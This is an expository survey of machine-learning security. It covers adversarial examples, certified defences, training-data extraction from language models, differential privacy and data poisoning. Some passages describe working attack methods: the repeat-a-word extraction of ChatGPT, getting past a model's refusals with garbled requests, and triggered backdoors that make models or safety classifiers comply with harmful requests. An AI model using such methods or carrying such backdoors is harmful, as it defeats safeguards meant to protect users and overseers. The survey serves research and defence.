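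Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training program. With θ for the model's parameters, the defender tries to solve:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each small batch of training pictures, the program first attacks the current model (the inner maximum) and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The program never finds the true maximum, only the most damaging change its attack reaches, so a defender who trains against a weak attack gets a model that resists only weak attacks.

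### Nine defences, then thirteen

Many designers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training or gave stronger protection. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine held against an attacker who knew the whole model, but gave no proofs. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. The team broke six of these completely and one partly.

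Athalye and his co-authors used fairly simple methods. One defence cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using operations such as JPEG compression that have no useful gradient. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so the attackers ran the cleaner as normal and then calculated the gradient as if it had done nothing. Accuracy fell to zero. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack on all the random choices as "computationally impossible". The attackers averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy dropped from 32.8% to 0.0%.

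A third defence re-encoded pixel values in coarse steps and combined this with adversarial training. Its designers claimed 80% accuracy under attack, but they had trained the model against an attack that the encoding weakened. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%.

The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

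Designers learned from this, and by 2020 nearly all of them were testing new defences with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from the main conferences to check whether this better testing had worked. They circumvented all thirteen, meaning that they reduced accuracy under attack to well below the published claim, and in most cases to no better than an undefended model's. They needed no new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

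Together the two teams tested 22 defences and found 20 weaker than claimed. Neither set was a random sample, since the first came from one conference and Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs for variety. But every defence had passed peer review, and most of the later ones had also passed an adaptive test run by their designers, so these checks gave poor assurance. The reason Athalye and colleagues give is that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender must show that there isn't one. Lampson described the same asymmetry in ordinary software. Tramèr's team add that good adaptive attacks can't be automated, so each new defence needs a skilled person to spend time trying to break it.

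### What the best defence costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now supplies some of that scrutiny. It runs every model through AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and then records any lower figure that an adaptive attack achieves. According to the *RobustBench* paper, AutoAttack alone lowered almost all the robustness figures that designers had originally published. These are some of the leaderboard's results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

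| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Model with a proof of robustness, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proven) |

The best entry comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The second-best entry adds a step to the same model. It scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected figure and calls that model the most robust.

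Bunzel's main contribution is to measure how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, which papers on robustness seldom report. He compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the loss was 8.5 points even though the attacker had only half the ε. The leading CIFAR-10 entry is only 1.1 points below the undefended model in the table, but it is a larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures. It is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier.

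Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks come. If every mistake does equal harm and we ignore the cost of training, the leading entry is worth using once attacks exceed about 1.5% of submitted pictures, because it then makes fewer mistakes than the undefended model. For the average robust model in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 set, the threshold is about 12%. Few photo-sorting apps would face attacks at either rate, but a filter that spammers constantly probe might.

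Even this overstates the defence's strength, because it assumes that attackers pick their pictures at random. At 73.71% accuracy under attack, the attacker succeeds on about 26% of pictures. An attacker who can use any picture needs about four tries on average, and can then repeat the successful one, as in Goodfellow's example.

Training on pictures only 32 pixels wide also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson's team used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. The curves also levelled off near 90%, however much computation the team assumed.

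To find out why, three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model, examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the leading model and judged that 727 no longer matched their labels. In some, the attack had changed a recognisable horse so much that people, like the model, took it for another animal. The policy was therefore slightly wrong, since it required the original label even when the picture's content had changed. Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The panel was small, but its finding is awkward for a field that chose this policy for its simplicity.

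### Why a classifier is not like a cipher

Cryptographers also face attackers who know the whole design, and they have done far better. They state the assumption that a scheme depends on, such as that no conventional computer can factor the product of two very large primes in a feasible time. They then choose a key long enough to make the attacker's work vastly greater than the user's. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The user encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, while an attacker trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and hardly affects the user's.

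A user runs a classifier once to classify a picture. An attacker who takes 1,000 gradient steps does perhaps 3,000 times as much work, since each step runs the model and then calculates a gradient, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model. If the model classifies a picture in a hundredth of a second, the attack takes about half a minute.

The main reason is that an attacker can get hints from a classifier. A key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does, so he can't tell that he was close. A classifier's loss rises a little with each good step, so he can tell that he is heading the right way. Designers can't easily remove this signal because training depends on it, and the калculation used to adjust the parameters can also be used to adjust the pixels. The obfuscated defences of 2018 hid the signal from one type of attack, but Athalye's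 team recovered an approximation good enough to attack with. Nobody has tied the security of a practical image classifier to the difficulty of a problem like factoring, so defenders have no such assumption to rely on when the hints seem to be gone.

Letting a model compute for longer before it answers is a little like using a longer cryptographic key. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this defence on models that take both pictures and text, and reports that extra computing helped more when developers had first made the model robust, even if only through light adversarial training. An earlier study of less robust models found that strong attacks still often succeeded when the models computed for longer. Neither result comes close to doubling the attacker's work for each small increase in the defender's, as a longer key does.

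### Defences with a proof

Athalye and his co-authors left out two ICLR defences because they came with proofs. Certified defences of this kind are the best evidence that assurance is possible for learned systems. The best known is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019. To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer wins with probability p, which must be more than one half, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The answer is then guaranteed to stay the same for every change δ whose length is less than:

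R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

The proof works because altering the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so only some of the votes can change. In the worst case, the winning answer's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − length/σ), which stays above one half until the length reaches R. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found δ, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

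With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so this certificate covers only about a third of the distance that the leaderboard allows. Covering all of it at the same p would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, where the whole range from dark to bright is 1, and few classifiers could recognise anything through that much noise.

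The system also has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives an R of about 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R rises to about 0.95. A hundredfold increase in work therefore extends the guarantee by about half, and the extra work falls on the honest user, whereas in cryptography that kind of burden falls on the attacker.

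A certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. A sticker or a change of camera angle can easily exceed R.

The model in the last row of the table has a different kind of proof. Its accuracy under attack is proven to be at least 32.24%, and existing attacks have already reduced it to 32.64%, so future attacks can lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points. The leading entry has no proven minimum. But the proven model gets more than half of ordinary pictures wrong, and hardly any buyer would accept that under Lampson's rule. The model dates from 2020, and a later one may offer a better trade-off. A defender can therefore get assurance for this policy, but usually with too great a loss of accuracy. This is a difference of degree from conventional software, where full proofs are also possible but rare.

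### The wrong game, or a useful one

Some researchers think that none of this has much to do with security. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018, as Evtimov and colleagues summarise it, that no realistic attack requires changes too small to see, and that the attacker has a cruder option in many of the situations that papers use as motivation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar complaint. Practitioners seem to agree. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools for dealing with them, and one response was that the subject "looks futuristic".

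Those who defend the game mostly concede this point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against real attackers as only one reason to study the problem. Another is to measure progress separately from accuracy, since a model can outperform people on ordinary pictures and do worse than any person on attacked ones. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes will also fail when larger ones are allowed.

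Passing the leaderboard's test isn't necessary for every system. Evtimov's team found that attackers couldn't alter the pixels directly in many of the systems they observed, and a model in such a system could fail the test and still be safe in service. A better reason to study the game is that it isolates the question of whether designers can make a model enforce a policy. The policy is simple, anyone can check whether a model has met it, and the attacker's powers are fixed. If designers can't make a model enforce even this policy, they have little reason to expect that training alone will make it enforce a vaguer one.

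Rando's team apply that reasoning to language models. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped break the image defences, and the team argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong answer, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful". Harm has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Attackers may be able to fool the judge too, and a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through the attacks that both miss. Jailbreaks also have no natural counterpart to ε, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the question looked like.

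Searching for attacks is also harder with text, because it comes in separate units that can't be nudged by 8/255 as a pixel can, so gradients help less. Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still finding better attacks than programs could. This mainly makes defences harder to evaluate, since a weak automatic attack makes any defence look strong, as it did in 2018.

They also consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent. A classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that a person can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. This reply is persuasive for jailbreaks but less so for prompt injection, where, as they acknowledge, the attacker's goal is often clear. For example, anyone can check whether an agent has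 sent an email that its owner did not authorise.

### Where the attacker's effort comes from

Papernot complained in 2018 that work on image classifiers ignored how much effort an attack takes. Athalye's team left it out because, they wrote, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, and designers should not claim security by limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps. They are right about an attacker who has a copy of the model and can let a computer run overnight, against whom even a tenfold increase in effort gives very little protection. Researchers now count the effort, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measures attacks on 30 robust models by how many times each attack runs the model forwards or backwards.

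In deployed systems, most of the attacker's work comes from obstacles outside the model. An attacker who can upload a file to an online service can replace the whole picture. To fool a camera, he has to either project an image, which takes careful positioning or expensive equipment, or make a physical object, which takes detailed knowledge of the model. Objects that fool depth sensors are harder to manufacture and easier for a bystander to notice. Evtimov's team therefore suggest combining different kinds of sensor, so that a modest expense for the defender imposes a much larger one on the attacker. They don't say how much larger, but they call for research that compares the two costs. Without that research, a buyer can't tell whether a second sensor is a better purchase than a more robust model.

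## Training with differential privacy: a guarantee and its price

Differential privacy offers a broader guarantee than the certificates for image classifiers, which cover only small changes to a picture. It limits what anyone can learn about one training record from a trained model, whatever they already know and however much computing power they have. In 2025 Google trained a language model entirely under this limit, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Whether a developer should accept that loss depends partly on how easily an attacker can extract training data from an ordinary model.

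### Getting training data back out

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. It sometimes memorises passages word for word, and an extraction attack tries to make it reproduce them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. To identify the copies, the team compared the output with nine terabytes of public text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in query fees, or about two cents each. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details such as phone numbers,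 16.9% contained memorised ones.

Ordinary testing would have missed this. With more conventional prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to such copies. When the team gave the model the beginnings of passages it had already reproduced, it completed only 3.5% of them. The attack worked only on that model, and OpenAI had 90 days to respond before publication. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presents two such attacks.

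Extraction also worked on commercial models in 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening words of a book and kept asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, for $2.44. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% for about $120, after the team got past its refusals with 258 garbled versions of the request. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. The team extracted nothing from a novel published after the models were trained, as expected. Most of the other attempts recovered less than a tenth of the book, and popular books exist in many copies online, so these results are little evidence of whether a record that appears only once could be extracted.

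Personal data can be even easier to collect. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Prompting the model 5,000 times with a blank email header produced 374 distinct addresses that appear in those emails.

Membership inference aims only to establish whether a particular record was in the training set. That can be damaging if, for example, everyone in the set attended the same HIV clinic. Researchers score these attacks by the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen outsider does, so guessing scores 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports that one of the strongest known attacks stayed below 0.7 in practical settings on models of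 up to a billion parameters. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a score of 0.876 against a model that had nearly memorised its training data. Small collections, such as one hospital's notes, may be at greater risk than a huge collection of web pages, because developers can easily train on them for too long.

### What epsilon allows

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't. Let M be the training procedure. M makes random choices, so it could produce many different models from the same data. Let S be any set of those possible models. In the standard form, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

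Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The limit also holds with D and D′ swapped. When ε (epsilon) is small, training produces nearly the same range of models with or without the record, so the finished model reveals little about it.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that Ms Jones's record was in the training set. Leaving δ aside, nothing he learns from the model can multiply his odds by more than e^ε. Starting from even odds, the most confident he can justifiably become is:

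e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, this is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73.1%. With ε = 8, it is 2,981 / 2,982, or 99.97%. If he had started with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion, it could rise to at most 0.27% with ε = 1 and 74.9% with ε = 8. These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them.

The δ (delta) term permits a small excess over the limit. It has to be tiny, because a program that published one full record chosen at random from a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about one in a million.

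No later analysis of the model can weaken the guarantee, unless the analyst goes back to the original data. The owner can therefore publish all the parameters. The guarantee doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute, so in this respect it is stronger than the guarantee most ciphers offer.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually meet the definition with DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training. It repeats four steps:

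1. *Select a batch.* The program includes each record with the same small probability, so an attacker can't be sure which steps used it.
2. *Clip each gradient.* The program calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. No example can now move the total by more than C.
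3. *Add noise.* The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σ × C to every entry, divides by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.
4. *Account for the total.* Every step reveals a little more, so the program keeps a running total of the privacy spent. Simply adding up each step's ε would overstate it, and better accounting methods give a lower total for the same noise.

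The noise is hard to tolerate because it affects every parameter. Google's model has about a billion parameters, and its developers used σ = 0.614 with batches of about 518,000 examples. After averaging, the noise in each entry is about a millionth of C. Across a billion entries, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04 C, which leaves a usable signal. With the same σ and 1,000 examples per batch, its length would be about 19 C, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most C.

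Private training therefore needs very large batches. Another remedy is to train fewer parameters, which *DP-SelFT* (2026) recommends for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The paper still describes a clear gap between the results of private and ordinary training.

The proof covers only programs that follow the steps. If the noise generator has a bug, or the program selects a batch differently than the accounting assumes, the guarantee could fail without any visible sign. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* therefore lists auditing among the tools in its software library, alongside clipping, noise and accounting. A developer still needs conventional assurance, but for a fairly short program instead of a billion parameters.

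### Teachers, a vote and a student

PATE leaves the training procedure unchanged and adds noise to the answers. The developer divides the records into separate shares, say 100, and trains a model called a teacher on each. The teachers vote on a label for each input, which must not itself be sensitive. The program adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest total. The developer then trains another model, called the student, on many of these labels and publishes it.

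How much a single record can matter, given that it affects only one vote, depends on how close the vote was. Suppose the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count:

- *95 votes to 5 for "cat".* Losing one vote makes it 94 to 6. "Cat" wins practically every time in both cases, so the released label reveals almost nothing about the record.
- *51 votes to 49 for "cat".* "Cat" wins about 55.6% of the time. If one teacher switches sides, this falls to 50%, so the label gives a small hint about the record.

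The 51-to-49 label is also much more likely to be wrong, so Papernot and his collaborators gained both accuracy and privacy by requiring strong agreement. The privacy gain depends on calculating privacy loss from the actual votes, since a worst-case calculation would assign the same loss to every label.

PATE has its own drawbacks. Each teacher is trained on only a hundredth of the data, and the student gets no labels for inputs on which the teachers disagree. Those inputs may include the unusual cases that a hospital most needs help with.

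### What Google's model gave up

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, describe the largest openly released language model that developers had trained privately from the start. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. From even odds, ε = 2 limits an attacker to 88.1% confidence. These are some of its scores, in per cent, beside those of two ordinary models:

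| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |

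VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, although GPT-2 is clearly ahead on HellaSwag. The comparison with Gemma 3 may exaggerate how much privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the data and older design of Gemma 2. The developers trained it for 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised processors, using about 53 trillion tokens of text, counting repeats. Two members of the team, Sinha and McKenna (2025), say in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma* that weakening the guarantee brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data.

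The largest gap is on TriviaQA, and the definition of differential privacy helps to explain it. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence. This protects a patient's diagnosis, but it also keeps the model from learning the date of an obscure battle, because differential privacy limits the influence of secrets and of rare but useful facts in the same way.

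A private model may also state falsehoods in place of facts it did not learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. They asked it to write each article from its title and used another model to check each claim against the original. For articles about AI, the originals supported 32.9% of the claims before any fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. At ε = 8, then, the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. The drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times.

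This limits how far Papernot's result extends. Accuracy and privacy improve together when the task depends on patterns that many records share, but they conflict when users want the model to learn something that appears in a single record. *LLM-CEG* did find that private training made a model better at predicting general text, but the ordinary model in that comparison had almost memorised its training data, and stopping its training earlier might have helped too.

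### Copies, shared secrets and large epsilons

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document occupies several sequences, and a person may appear in hundreds. Sinha and colleagues report that their sampling could include the same document up to seven times and that the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly, because the ε for a group of k records can be as high as k times the ε for one. With five copies, ε = 2 becomes ε = 10, and the ceiling on the attacker's confidence rises from 88.1% to 99.995%.

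Google's own test found no memorisation in about a million samples from the training data. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases, using about 14,500 sequences that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first half of each sequence, VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model of twice the size. They couldn't check whether Google had trained on those sequences. Even if it had, the result would not contradict the guarantee, which is very weak for text that appears five times.

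Choosing a larger unit would help. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together is better where developers can tell which data belong to whom. On the open web, they usually can't. But even a larger unit would not protect a secret that appears in many people's records, such as a password that fifty employees have mentioned in their emails, because removing any one employee's emails would hardly change what the model learned. The Enron addresses may well be an example, since an employee's address appears in every message he sent or received.

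Critics also object to large values of ε, since a ceiling of 99.97% hardly restricts membership inference. One defence is the report in *LLM-CEG* that ε = 8 protected a model as well as ε = 0.5 against the attack it tested. But a developer who relies on that result is trusting a test against a known attack, which is the kind of assurance that failed for the image defences. A better defence is that large values still protect secrets that are hard to guess. If a model has never seen Ms Jones's ten-digit phone number, it has a one in ten billion chance of producing the number in one random guess. Training with ε = 8 on a single record containing the number raises that chance to at most about one in three million, plus δ. So ε = 8 may be adequate against extraction while offering almost no guarantee about membership.

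Many developers avoid the worst losses in performance by starting from a model that someone else trained on public text without differential privacy, and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create "a false sense of security", because the original model may already have memorised personal information and fine-tuning doesn't remove it. For this reason, Google's download page, *vaultgemma 1b*, suggests VaultGemma as a starting point for work on health and financial records. The hospital would then have a guarantee for the original training data as well as for its own records, but it would be building on a much weaker model.

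### Who pays for a leak

Lampson's rule explains much of the reluctance to train large models with differential privacy. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from a model, and private training would degrade the model enough to lose a tenth of that. Suppose also that a damaging leak has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost the developer $5 million. Private training would then cost $1 million a year to prevent an expected loss of at most $50,000 a year, so the developer declines.

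Lampson's rule can give a different answer when the losses of the people in the training data are included. If the same leak would cost them $200 million in total, their expected loss is $2 million a year, and private training is worth the price. The developer leaves this loss out of his calculation unless a court or regulator makes him pay for it. The people in the data often aren't his customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

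Developers can also use cheaper measures, such as filtering personal details from the training data, removing duplicates and blocking outputs that match known text. The extraction attacks show that these measures are imperfect, but under Lampson's rule differential privacy is worth only the risk it removes beyond what they already remove. Sinha and colleagues found that successive versions of Gemma trained without differential privacy memorised less, which leaves less risk for differential privacy to remove.

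The rule would favour private training most for small collections of sensitive records, where leaks do the most harm and the organisation holding them is more likely to be liable. But the noise also affects training most on these collections, because they are too small to fill the large batches that reduce its effect. Another reason for slow adoption, according to Papernot, is that privacy methods have been complicated and hard to understand.

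Even a buyer who understands ε can't put it straight into Lampson's inequality, which requires the reduction in the probability of a loss, whereas ε only limits how much one record can change that probability. Lowering ε from 8 to 0.5 puts a tighter limit on attacks that nobody has invented yet, which matters because leaked records can't be made secret again. If today's attacks do equally badly against both settings, testing with them won't show this benefit, and a developer has no past losses from which to estimate its value.

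## Poisoned training data and the cost of recovery

Recovering a classical system is often as routine as restoring last night's backup or patching a faulty line of code. A poisoned model has no faulty line to patch, because training mixes the effect of the poison into the same parameters that hold everything else the model learned. Poisoning should still be easier to fix than a leak, because the developer has the model, the training program and usually the data. The developer can retrain the model, try to repair it or withdraw it, and the cost of recovery in Lampson's rule depends on which of these works.

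### Buying a place in the training data

Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could get poisoned examples into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. When an image dataset is only a list of links and captions, each developer has to download the pictures again. Some of the linked domains have expired since the maintainer compiled the list, and anyone can buy one and serve any pictures they like from the old addresses.

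At 2023 prices, someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. To see whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought some of the domains that had hosted their pictures, served no pictures and logged the visitors. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, of their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. A second attack, which made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

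Attackers can poison Wikipedia data in a different way. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict roughly when an article will be copied and edit it just beforehand, so that the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, though bans and limits on editing would lower the figure.

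Both attacks are cheap and need little skill, but the team found no sign that anyone had used the first. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and none looked malicious.

### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were 0.1%, for example, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

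The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

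The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase ended above 200 for models of every size, and with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. More clean data did not dilute the poison enough to prevent the attack, and a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert it.

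A backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it is of little use to a thief. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* notes that it is still unclear whether the method could make a model write insecure code. Souly and colleagues did use fine-tuning to implant a more harmful behaviour, teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But a stranger who can edit web pages usually can't edit a company's fine-tuning data. The study also doesn't show that a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that follows, or that 250 documents would suffice for a much larger model. Nor does it show that an outsider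 could get poisoned documents past a developer's filters, because the researchers inserted the documents themselves.

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies an insider at an AI company who uses access to the fine-tuning data to poison a safety classifier, a model that screens requests for dangerous content. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier ignore harmful requests containing a trigger, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. On one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 32 examples let through 67 of 100 harmful test requests and 128 let through all of them, although the team trained only one model for each number of poisoned examples. The poisoned classifiers sometimes became easier to fool in other ways, but often by too little for testers to notice. Those tests used fixed sets of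 attacks, and human testers who adapted their attacks might have noticed more.

Bowers and colleagues point out that the insider could instead hide a backdoor in the ordinary code around the classifier. He might prefer to poison the data because companies often lack a standard process for reviewing it. They suggest restricting who can access the data, which is the principle of least privilege.

### Thompson's compiler

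Classical security also has a famous backdoor that reviewers could not find by reading source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson then deleted both from the compiler's source code. Recompiling both programs from their clean source with the altered compiler would put the backdoor back.

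Training resembles compiling, with the data as the source code and the parameters as the compiled program. If a backdoor comes from poisoned training data, the developer can remove it by retraining without that data. The victim of Thompson's compiler had no such remedy, because the compiler inserted its backdoor even when the source code was clean. A developer who starts from someone else's model can face a similar problem, since fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor that is already in the parameters.

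The developer is also worse off because comparing a suspect model with a retrained one does not reliably reveal tampering. David Wheeler later showed how to expose a compiler like Thompson's by building its source code with a second, independent compiler, using the result to build the source again, and comparing the final program with the suspect one bit by bit. This works because the same source can be made to produce exactly the same program every time. But two training runs on the same data usually end with different parameters, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

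The tools that protect files also work for training data with little change. A *cryptographic hash* is a short number computed from a file's contents, and altering the file changes the number. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, a developer can discard any picture that has changed since, which defeats the attacker who bought the domain. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have added hashes. A digital signature can also confirm who published the list, as it does for software.

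Hash checks reject more legitimate files here than they do for software, because web pictures often change for reasons other than tampering. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would discard 62% of the pictures still online, most of which had probably only been resized or re-encoded.

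A hash or signature doesn't show that a file was safe to begin with. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds learned that attackers had tampered with its build process and that the company had signed and shipped the result. Provenance records, which list where each item came from and which models trained on it, don't establish safety either, but they lower the cost of recovery because a developer can use them to identify which models to retrain once somebody finds the poison.

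Delaying the release of snapshots can also help. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, it would catch about 90% of the vandalism that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% if it held each one for five minutes.

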